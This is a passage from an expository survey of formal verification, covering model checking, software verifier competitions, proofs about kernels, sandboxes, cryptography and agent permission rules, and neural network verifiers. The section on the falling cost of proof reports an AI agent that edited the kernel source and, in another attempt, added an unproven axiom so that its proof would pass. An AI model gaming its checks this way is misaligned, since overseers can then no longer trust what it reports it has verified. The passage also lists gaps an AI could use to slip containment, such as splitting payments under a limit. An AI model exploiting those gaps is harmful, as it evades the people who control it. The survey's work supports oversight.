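A companion study, *Optimizing Symbolic Model Checking for Statecharts* by Chan, Anderson and colleagues, analyzed a research model of the Boeing 777's electrical power distribution. The model had only about $10^{27}$ states, yet none of the nontrivial checks were feasible until the team optimized the method. One of the most effective optimizations added a counter to the model. This increased the number of variables, reachable states and search steps, but substantially reduced the time and memory required.

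The checks exposed flaws that extensive simulation had missed. For instance, a circuit breaker that recovered from a failure could stay in its old position, so one generator kept powering both main circuits after the fault had gone. Another counterexample showed that the team had misread the requirements by expecting both backup circuits to survive any two failures, when only one had to.

Both studies left out the physical world. Chan and colleagues could not check that "two aircraft will not collide if the pilots follow" the advice, because the TCAS II specification did not describe how pilots and aircraft respond. Their positive results hold for any behaviour of the pilot and the aircraft, as long as the inputs do not change while TCAS II is calculating. But those results cover what the system displays, not whether the advice keeps aircraft apart. Even with a description of the aircraft,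 the team would have had to multiply speeds by times. Two functions in the specification already multiplied or divided such quantities, and the team had replaced their results with arbitrary values.

### How much ordinary software can tools check?

Programs are usually harder to check than circuits because they can request more memory as they run and repeat a loop any number of times. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the 2026 Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which compares fully automatic tools. Its main part has 36,402 tasks, each pairing a C program with one of six properties, such as that the program always terminates or never misuses memory. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

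In the largest category, tools check whether a program can ever reach a particular function call. The winner, CPAchecker, solved 8,053 of the 14,375 tasks, or 56 per cent, with two false alarms and no wrong proofs. The winner in the category for arithmetic overflow solved 82 per cent. In the category closest to everyday software, which includes Linux device drivers and standard command-line tools, the winner solved 44 per cent. These percentages depend on which programs people have contributed to the competition, so they are only a rough guide to software in general.

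The scoring strongly discourages guessing. A correct proof earns two points and a correctly identified bug earns one, while a false alarm loses 16 and a wrong proof loses 32. Even so, the overall winner, UAutomizer, reported three faulty programs as correct, and the third-placed tool for concurrent programs made the same error 22 times.

SV-COMP guards against wrong answers partly by requiring tools, for many properties, to supply a "witness", such as a set of invariants, that a separate program can check. In the largest category, CPAchecker gave 365 correct answers that earned no points because no checker confirmed the witness. For 2026, the organizers cut the time limit for checking a witness of correctness from 15 minutes to 5, to encourage tools to produce witnesses that are much easier to check than the original task is to solve.

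### Checking a system and solving a game

A model checker testing AG safe needs to find only one bad path to refute it. It treats everything the model leaves open, such as a sensor reading or a pilot's reaction, as a choice that might go the wrong way. In effect, it solves a one-player game in which the player tries to break the system. A counterexample is a weak solution of that game, which *Lex-Partitioning* (2012), a paper on solving games with decision diagrams, describes in the one-player case as a plan for reaching the best outcome.

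A game solver has to find a reply to every move by the other side, so retrograde analysis needs a second rule for the opponent's positions. A model checker uses one rule, adding every state that can reach its set in one step. This is enough for a finished system, whose responses are already determined. An engineer who wants to know whether any controller could keep a machine safe has to solve the two-player version of the problem.

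Decision diagrams can handle both rules together, as they have for Connect Four. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, first computed the set of positions that can arise after each number of discs, just as a model checker computes reachable states, then worked backwards from the full board to divide each set into wins, draws and losses. This took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory. The resulting tables store the values of all 4,531,985,219,092 positions in 89.6 gigabytes, or about 0.16 bits per position, which is less than half of what the Syzygy chess tables need.

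An earlier attempt at the same board would have taken an estimated 93 days on a machine with 192 gigabytes of memory. Much of the improvement came from a more compact way of writing positions as bits. Earlier researchers used two bits per cell, while Böck used one bit per cell plus an extra row. In each column, the highest 1 marks the lowest free cell, and the bits below it show whose discs are there. This encoding reduced the diagram of all possible positions from 95 million nodes to 60 million. With the older encoding, 128 gigabytes was not enough to solve the game.

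The 60 million nodes cover about 76,000 positions each, because simple rules about turns and falling discs largely determine which positions can arise. Who wins follows a much less regular pattern, so the diagrams of the results for positions with 27 discs needed more than 1.1 billion nodes, with fewer than 190 positions per node. Adding a seventh row to the board multiplies the number of positions by 36 and the peak number of nodes by 7.5, and Böck's program took almost two days just to count the positions on that board.

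## Which properties of the software around an AI can be proved?

A trained AI model is a large collection of numbers that does nothing until ordinary software runs it. That software feeds text or images to the model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or sending a message. The operating system controls which files and parts of memory each program can use. Proving properties of these layers doesn't require understanding the neural network, because a proof can cover every output the network might produce.

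The automatic tools in SV-COMP left many ordinary programs undecided after 15 minutes. A proof assistant has no such time limit, but somebody has to come up with the invariants.

### Proof by invariant

Suppose a program copies an input of $n$ bytes into a buffer, a stretch of memory with room for $s$ bytes at positions 0 to $s - 1$. It rejects the input if $n > s$. Otherwise it sets a counter $i$ to 0 and, while $i < n$, copies byte $i$ of the input into position $i$ of the buffer and adds 1 to $i$. The specification is that the program never writes outside the buffer. Writing past the end of the buffer is called a buffer overflow, and attackers can often use one to take control of a machine.

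The invariant is $0 \le i \le n \le s$. It holds at the start, because $i$ is 0 and the program has already rejected any input that is too long. Suppose it holds and the loop runs once more. The loop continues only if $i < n$, so the program writes to a position below $s$, which is inside the buffer. Adding 1 then brings $i$ to at most $n$, so the invariant still holds. So no round writes outside the buffer. The loop also ends, because $n - i$ falls by 1 in every round and can't go below 0.

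The proof has a step for each part of the program rather than for each input. A gigabyte of input makes the loop run a billion times, but the same few lines of the proof cover every iteration, whatever the bytes are. If the programmer had written $i \le n$ instead of $i < n$, the proof would fail at the case $i = n = s$, where the program writes one position past the end of the buffer. A tester would see that overflow only with an input that exactly fills the buffer.

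In real software the invariants are much harder to find, because they must describe thousands of loops and data structures that affect one another. The classic example is the microkernel seL4, a minimal version of a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), seL4 became the first formally verified general-purpose kernel in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years.

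### Memory safety in 123 libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for crashes in open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. It uses fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. In each test, a small program called an entry point passes the input to one part of a library.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to turn such tests into proofs, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. They took the expected outcome of each test as the property to prove, which is that the compiled program (the machine instructions a computer runs) exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of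 the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

There are about $2^{537{,}000{,}000}$ inputs under 64 MB. A fuzzer that had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $2^{89}$ of them. The proofs are long, but their length depends on the program, not on the number of inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It gives about 180 million lines in all.

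If code violates a property, no proof of that property exists, so a failed proof attempt can reveal a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. When a library needed such a fix, the proof applies to the repaired code and doesn't protect users who still run the old version. Claude could not find proofs for some entry points. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

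The theorems hold for a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget and all its libraries built in, running on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions. Most laptops and servers use x86 processors, for which a compiler turns the same source code into different instructions that the proof does not cover. x86 is harder to model, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented an end-to-end proof for a complete x86 program under Linux and believes it is the first published.

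A proof that a program never crashes also does not rule out logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. For example, a library could accept every password without ever crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Proving that code has no logic bugs requires a specification of what the code should do. Zlib, a common compression format, has a public standard, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows it. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how programs in that subset should behave. Python has no official formal definition, so the team compared the interpreter with standard Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed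 for 99.95 per cent of them, and the rest were known edge cases. The proof covers every program in the subset, but the evidence that the description matches standard Python comes from a sample.

### Cryptography

Encryption protects an AI company's model files and the messages between an agent and the services it uses. It is unusually easy to specify, since public standards already describe most algorithms step by step. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of code in and around SymCrypt, the cryptographic library Microsoft uses in Windows. Their tools translate code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI agents prove that the code gives the result the standard prescribes for every permitted input. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*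 reports complete proofs for the versions of the SHA-3 and ML-KEM algorithms that already run in test releases of Windows.

One small function, simplified from ML-KEM, finds the remainder when a number is divided by 3,329. To avoid a slow division, it uses two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. The theorem is that, for every input below 6,658, no step overflows and the result is the true remainder. Larger functions call this one, and their proofs can reuse the theorem without a second analysis of this function's code.

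Somebody still has to copy the standard into Lean correctly. Ho and colleagues keep the Lean version as close to the standard as possible, often line by line, so that a reviewer can compare them. They also run the Lean version on official test cases and prove general facts about it, such as that decryption reverses encryption. A copying mistake would probably make one of these checks fail.

The proofs do not cover timing leaks. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of the secret key is 1, an attacker who measures the time can work out the key, even though every output is correct. SymCrypt's programmers write code that should take the same time whatever the key is, but the theorems cover only the code's results. The team looks for leaks with fuzzing and other analysis of the compiled code, which gives weaker assurance than a proof. The team also assumes that the Rust compiler and the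 translation into Lean are correct.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code avoids relying on the compiler. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how its agents verified the core protections of Signal, an encrypted messaging service, down to machine instructions. Kohli and Chaudhuri report that the proofs run to more than three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, citing the accompanying paper.

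The agents worked on a small command-line program that uses Signal's library to start conversations between two people and exchange messages. They proved that an attacker cannot read or forge messages, that stealing today's keys does not reveal earlier messages, and that a conversation can become private again after keys are stolen. These theorems assume that the basic cryptographic operations are hard for an ordinary computer to break, which nobody has proved. A separate theorem about future quantum computers covers only the secrecy of the opening exchange, and assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key.

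To check the method, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and obtained proofs that each version violated a security theorem. The project did not cover key generation, so if a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could read the messages even though all the theorems still held.

### Isolating a program that nobody has verified

To contain an AI, engineers need to run unverified programs, including code the AI has just written, without letting them interfere with the rest of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved that xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel from MIT, does this. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code and runs several programs at once on several processor cores.

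Processors run ordinary programs in a restricted mode called user mode. In this mode, a page table maps every address a program uses to a physical memory location, and the program can reach only the locations in the table. Only the kernel can change the table. When a program attempts something forbidden or asks the kernel for a service, the processor stops running it and jumps to a fixed place in the kernel. Engineers call this jump a trap.

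Kaashoek and Zeldovich's invariant is that the processor is in user mode, the page table leads only to memory that belongs to the program, and every trap leads to the right place in the kernel. The invariant doesn't restrict which instructions that memory contains. The proof starts from an arbitrary state that satisfies the invariant and covers everything the processor could do next. In every case, either the invariant still holds or the processor has trapped into the kernel, which has its own proof. By induction, no program can break out, however long it runs.

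The researchers' original invariant also required the processor core to be awake, but through the exercise they discovered, unexpectedly, that an ordinary program can put the core to sleep with a RISC-V instruction. This was harmless because an interrupt can still wake the core, so they changed the invariant to allow it.

On top of the kernel proof, they proved a theorem about the whole system, from keyboard input to console text. If a user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. A user can also run an unverified program in a sandbox, a restricted environment. The program can print anything, but it cannot corrupt the kernel, and it cannot change files unless the program that started it passed on a file that was already open.

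These are all safety properties. A kernel that froze immediately would satisfy them, so the researchers also ran xv6 to confirm that it prints something. The proof does not rule out one program using up the processor's time and leaving the others waiting forever.

Hardware faults are another gap. The theorem covers restarts after a power cut at any moment, but it assumes that memory keeps the values programs write to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to the kernel. xv6 is also tiny compared with Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code and runs most AI services.

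### Access control and information flow

Access control determines what isolated programs may share. In seL4, a program can act on a file, a device or another program only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token for that object. In 2011 the seL4 team proved that a program can change only what its capabilities allow, and that programs cannot exceed the original policy by passing capabilities to each other. This first security proof covered one older type of ARM processor. OpenNET reports that in 2026 the project completed the security verification for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design in most phones.

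A kernel with such a proof also enforces any mistakes in its access policy. If an administrator accidentally gives an agent a capability for the payroll database, seL4 will let the agent use it, as the theorem requires. xv6's sandbox has the same weakness, since a badly written program can pass an open file to the program it is supposed to restrict. A tool could check a written policy for such mistakes, but only if somebody had specified what the policy was meant to prevent.

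Proving that software prevents changes is easier than proving that it keeps secrets. A program keeps a secret from an observer if any two runs that differ only in the secret look the same to the observer. This is a statement about pairs of runs, so it is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and a single log isn't enough to refute it. One way to prove it is to imagine two copies of the system running side by side with different secrets. The invariant is that everything the observer can see is the same in both copies.

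In 2013, the seL4 team proved that their kernel prevents leaks between programs when it is configured to divide the machine into fixed partitions. The proof did not cover timing, so one program could still signal to another by varying how long its work takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved that xv6 prevents leaks, even those that do not depend on timing.

Even a perfect proof of secrecy would have limited use for many AI agents. An assistant that reads its owner's email and writes replies needs a path from private messages to the outside world. A strict information-flow policy would forbid that path, and a looser one would have to distinguish an appropriate reply from one that reveals too much. That distinction depends on what the words mean, which nobody has specified precisely.

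### Rules for what an agent may do

Many agents cannot act directly. They send requests to ordinary software, which checks each one against rules before carrying it out. Suppose one rule is that the agent can't make a payment above $100 without a person's approval. To prove that the software enforces this rule, engineers need to show that every route to the payment system goes through the check, and that the check refuses unapproved payments above $100. Both claims are about ordinary code, and proving them requires no assumptions about why the model made the request.

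Some of the general facts that such a check needs have been proved for Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules that Amazon released in 2023. Its developers proved in Lean that Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding something always overrides a rule permitting it. They proved this for a model of the software, and compared the model with the Rust code that customers run by testing both on many random requests.

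Toolkits for building agents are beginning to get similar attention. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had Claude write a formal version of one such toolkit, the Claude Agent SDK. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but note that it does not prove the code correct.

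Even a correct check enforces only the rule as written. An agent could make fifty payments of $99 without breaking the $100 rule. A daily limit would stop that and be just as easy to verify, but somebody has to think of it. Permission to run arbitrary commands is worse, because a single approved command could do something that another rule is meant to prevent.

### The falling cost of proof

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification much cheaper. His main argument was that a model's mistakes do no harm here, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. The length of a proof matters little to a checker. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days and Lean checked. The projects above bear out much of the prediction:

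| Software | Size | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| SymCrypt and additions | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 | About a week per new algorithm, plus a few days of review |
| OSS-Fuzz entry points | 18,000 instructions in one program | 600,000 for that program | A few weeks for all 239 |
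| Signal test program | | 3 to 6.5 million | Four weeks |

The rows are not directly comparable. seL4's original proof covered its C code and assumed the compiler was correct, while the xv6 proof covers compiled instructions. The proofs also establish different properties, and proving that a program never crashes is usually easier than proving that it does the right thing. The best comparison is within a single project. Ho and colleagues initially needed about six months to verify one component of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week.

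People still do a lot of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall structure of the xv6 proof and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They also had to watch for shortcuts. One agent couldn't prove a fact about how xv6 creates files because of a real bug in another part of the kernel. It changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work, and the researchers caught this because it had no permission to alter the official code. In another attempt it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, and they caught that because an automatic report listed every axiom the theorem depended on.

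Kleppmann's argument therefore holds only if somebody also reviews the axioms and definitions.

### Why "verified" software still has bugs

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) makes a broader version of this objection. A person can easily check a bug report by running the failing case. A claim that software is "verified" covers every case, so a single error in the specification or in the model of the machine can undermine it, and a person has to read both to find out. Keles points out that even well-known verified systems had bugs. When proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on them, and others reviewed them and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, far more than that community can review. He wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified" and name the properties they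 have proved.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow found by fuzzing a verified version of zlib. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs alongside a compiled Lean program. The proof assumed that this code was correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model.

The usual reply is that a proof confines the possible errors to a smaller trusted base. Both bugs were in that base, one in code outside the proof and the other in the model. Leip argues that working with compiled programs shrinks the trusted base further, because the proof no longer depends on the compiler or on a model of the programming language. Keles accepts this but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since the models of the processor and of Linux are still large. In the Signal project, the specifications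 and the processor model total about 26,000 lines, which is far less than the millions of lines of proof but three times as long as the seL4 kernel.

The reply is stronger when more proofs share the same trusted base. The proofs for all 239 of Anthropic's entry points used one definition of a crash and one model of the machine, so checking that definition and model improves confidence in every proof. Similarly, people can verify a sandbox once and use it for any program. Rules for an agent's actions are different because each company writes its own. Keles compares software to a car, where engineers can define precisely what the engine should do but have no formula for a comfortable seat. Process isolation can be defined precisely, like the engine's behavior, but a rule that an assistant should never embarrass its owner is much harder to define, like the comfort of the seat.

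## Which properties of a neural network can be checked completely today?

The proofs about kernels and sandboxes hold whatever the model outputs, so they don't show whether any particular output is right. Proving anything about the outputs requires analysing the network itself. In one respect this is easier than analysing ordinary software, because most networks perform a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps with no open-ended loops. But the network's structure comes from training, so a verifier can't draw on a programmer's reasoning to find an invariant.

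### A function made of flat pieces

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. In verification research, the function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

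Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The claim is that $y \le 3$ for every input. A unit is on if its total is positive and off otherwise. The possible inputs form a square, and the lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 = 0$ are its diagonals, which cut it into four triangles. Within each triangle the on-off pattern is fixed, so $y$ follows a plain linear formula:

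| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Formula for $y$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| on | off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| off | on | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

So $y$ never exceeds 2, which proves the claim. The graph of $y$ has four flat pieces that meet along the diagonals.

Every ReLU network is a function of this kind. A network with $n$ units has at most $2^n$ on-off patterns, and for each pattern a computer can efficiently find the largest value of a linear formula over a region with flat sides. A verifier that checked every pattern would therefore be complete, but a network with 300 units could have $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

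Many of these patterns never occur. If 300 units in a single layer receive two inputs, each unit divides the plane of possible inputs along one line, and 300 lines cut a plane into at most 45,151 pieces. With five inputs the limit is about 20 billion, and with 300 inputs all $2^{300}$ patterns are possible. The number of inputs therefore matters as much as the number of units. Further layers can cut the pieces again. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, but a verifier often doesn't need to examine most of the pieces.

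### Bound propagation

A verifier can also calculate the range of values each unit could have, one layer at a time, instead of examining patterns. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of $h_2$, so $y$ lies between 0 and 4. This is correct, but it doesn't prove that $y \le 3$, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown". The bound is too loose because it allows both units to be 2 at once, although $h_1$ is 2 only when $x_2$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 2 only when $x_2$ is −1.

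A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a unit's total $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the graph of ReLU over that range lies on or below a straight line joining its two ends:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

Here $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the right-hand side is $z/2 + 1$. This gives $h_1 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 + 1$ and $h_2 \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$. Adding the two cancels $x_2$ and leaves $y \le x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3. Linear bounds prove the claim without considering any patterns, though they would not prove that $y \le 2.5$.

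Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph of ReLU, so a verifier can use any of these lines as a sound lower bound. A program can therefore adjust the slopes of thousands of such lines to tighten the final bound, using much the same methods that train networks.

A unit needs no approximation if its total cannot change sign. Suppose the claim covers only inputs with $x_1$ between 0.75 and 0.85 and $x_2$ between 0.05 and 0.15. Then $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 0.8 and $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.6, so both units are always on and $y$ is exactly $2x_1$. Small regions are much easier to verify because fewer units can switch between on and off within them.

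### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. Suppose it uses only the simple ranges that gave $y \le 4$, and splits on whether $h_1$ is on or off. If $h_1$ is off, it contributes nothing, so $y$ is at most 2 and this case is finished. If $h_1$ is on, the bound is still 4, so the verifier splits again on $h_2$. Then $y = 2x_1$ if both are on and $y = x_1 + x_2$ if only $h_1$ is on, and $y$ is at most 2 in either case.

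This took three cases instead of four because the verifier didn't have to split on $h_2$ when $h_1$ was off. In a larger network, the verifier can skip far more cases. If it finishes a case in a network of 300 units after 20 splits, that one calculation covers up to $2^{280}$ patterns. The method is also complete for ReLU networks, because only linear formulas remain once the verifier has fixed every unit.

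A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it cuts the range of $x_2$ at 0, $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 1 in the upper half, so $h_2 \le 1$ and $h_1 \le 2$. In the lower half the two bounds swap. In both halves $y \le 3$, so the simple ranges are enough for the proof. Splitting works well with a handful of inputs, but a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting the range of each one once gives more than $10^{924}$ boxes.

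Most tools also search directly for a counterexample. They start from an input and repeatedly adjust it to bring the output closer to breaking the rule.

### Drone collision avoidance

In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier that extended the standard simplex method for linear problems to ReLU units. It split a unit into its two cases only when it had to. They tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the drone and the other aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score.

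Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) to stay below a fixed limit when an intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

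Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that by 2025 three tools could answer all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Faster hardware accounts for some of the progress, but branching is essential. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which computes linear bounds without branching, proved only 54 of the 139.

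These proofs cover all of the infinitely many inputs in five-dimensional regions, without sampling. But each proof is only about the advice that one network gives at one moment, not what happens to the aircraft as it follows a series of advisories.

### What the best tools can decide

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. Each task, or instance, combines a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, most of which have a graphics card. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew. That year's competition had 16 regular sets of instances and 9 extended sets, which fewer teams had voted to include. The July 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular sets and 6 extended sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition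 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

α,β-CROWN, developed by an international team led from the University of Illinois, won in both years. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases at once on a graphics card. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to a way of using each split to tighten the bounds. It decided 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances in 2025 (95 per cent) and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026 (94 per cent).

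A decided instance is not necessarily good news about the network. In 2026, 1,182 of the winner's answers were counterexamples and 1,982 were proofs. The overall percentages also depend heavily on one easy set, safeNLP, which supplied 1,080 instances in each year. Without it, the winner's share in 2025 falls to 92 per cent. The 2025 results for individual sets show more:

| Set | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
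|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 87.5% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 (full-size photographs) | 150,528 | 138 million | At most 20 minutes on average | 100% |

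A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool decided every instance for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed. The transformers multiply computed values by each other, not only by fixed weights, so their output is not made of flat pieces. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transformer set excludes instances that simple bounds could prove. These transformers have only two or three layers, far fewer than those used as language models.

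Another set, Relusplitter, shows that the difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than the function it computes. Its networks are existing ones rewritten to give the same output for every input but with more units whose bounds do not determine whether they are on or off. In 2025 α,β-CROWN decided 78 per cent of these instances, and the next best tool decided 35 per cent.

Results are still improving on some of the harder sets. On CIFAR-100, the winner's share rose from 64.5 per cent in 2025 to 80 per cent in 2026, although the sampled photographs may differ between the years. These figures cover the problems researchers choose to submit, and the α,β-CROWN team itself proposed several of the sets, including CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers.

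### What the properties mean

Most of the image properties are local robustness properties, which require a network's decision to stay the same throughout a small region around one input. Typically, each colour value may change by up to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, each value can move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For a photograph with 3,072 values, that allows about $3^{3072}$ altered versions, a number with 1,466 digits. A successful proof covers all of them and all the fractional values in between.

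The permitted changes are often tiny in practical terms. In one set, MetaRoom, a robot's camera moves slightly while pointed at an object. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a 0.01 millimetre shift and a 0.00025 degree rotation.

Other sets contain rules about inputs and outputs that apply over wider ranges. For example, a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last must keep its prediction within an expected range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges. A network that finds records in a database must keep its error below a limit. A network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid must produce a plan that doesn't break the physical limits of the power lines by more than a set amount. Engineers can state such rules directly because each input and output is a quantity with a known meaning.

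A rule about the meaning of a sentence has to be replaced with a rule about numbers before it can be checked. The safeNLP set contains small networks that recognise, for example, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated variants of a sentence with the same meaning, converted them all to numbers, and found the smallest box containing all the results. The property to be checked is that the network gives every point in the box the same correct label.

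In 2025 α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 of these instances in at most 20 seconds each, and 647 of the properties were false. The proofs for the other 433 do not show that the network recognises every way of asking the question. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning. The proofs also do not cover the model that produces the 30 numbers.

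### Why robustness at tested points does not extend to others

A local robustness proof constrains a network's behaviour only within one small region of inputs. For example, a network might be provably robust around 10,000 photographs of road signs and still misclassify any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The sticker changes some pixels by far more than 1/255, so pictures containing it lie outside every verified region.

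Those regions cover almost none of the possible inputs. With 3,072 values per image and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, the boxes around 10,000 images fill at most about $10^{-6464}$ of the input space. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since nearly all of the space is noise that no camera would record. But nobody can define precisely which images a camera could record, so a verifier can't restrict itself to those. The proportion of test images with a proof can be used to estimate the proportion for new images of the same kind, but this gives only statistical assurance.

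An operator could instead run the verifier on each new image as it arrives, which can take minutes per image. This would show whether the decision was stable but not whether it was correct, since even a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable.

No useful classifier can be robust on every input. If a network labels some images "cat" and others "dog", two almost identical images on either side of the boundary between them get different labels. A global property, which covers untested inputs as well, has to allow for this. It might limit how much the scores can change between nearby images, or require robustness only where the network is confident.

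As with secrecy, either version compares two runs, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. It must also cover the whole input space, where few units are always on or always off and the bounds become loose. The competition had no standard way to write such comparisons until 2026, when it introduced a specification language in which properties can involve several networks or several runs of one network.

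Checking global properties is already practical for networks with very few inputs. One set in the competition contains networks with two inputs and between 17,000 and 67 million parameters, and each property covers the entire permitted range of both inputs. In 2025 five tools decided all 32 instances, though these networks have an unusually regular structure.

Another set, cersyve, comes from control engineering. Each of its networks is meant to mark which states of a machine are safe. The specification requires that every marked state obeys the safety limits and is followed by a marked state, so the marked states form an invariant. The properties cover a whole bounded state space, but the machines have only two to six state variables and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. In 2026 three tools decided all 12 instances, and the specification held in six and failed in six.

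### Training a network to be easier to verify

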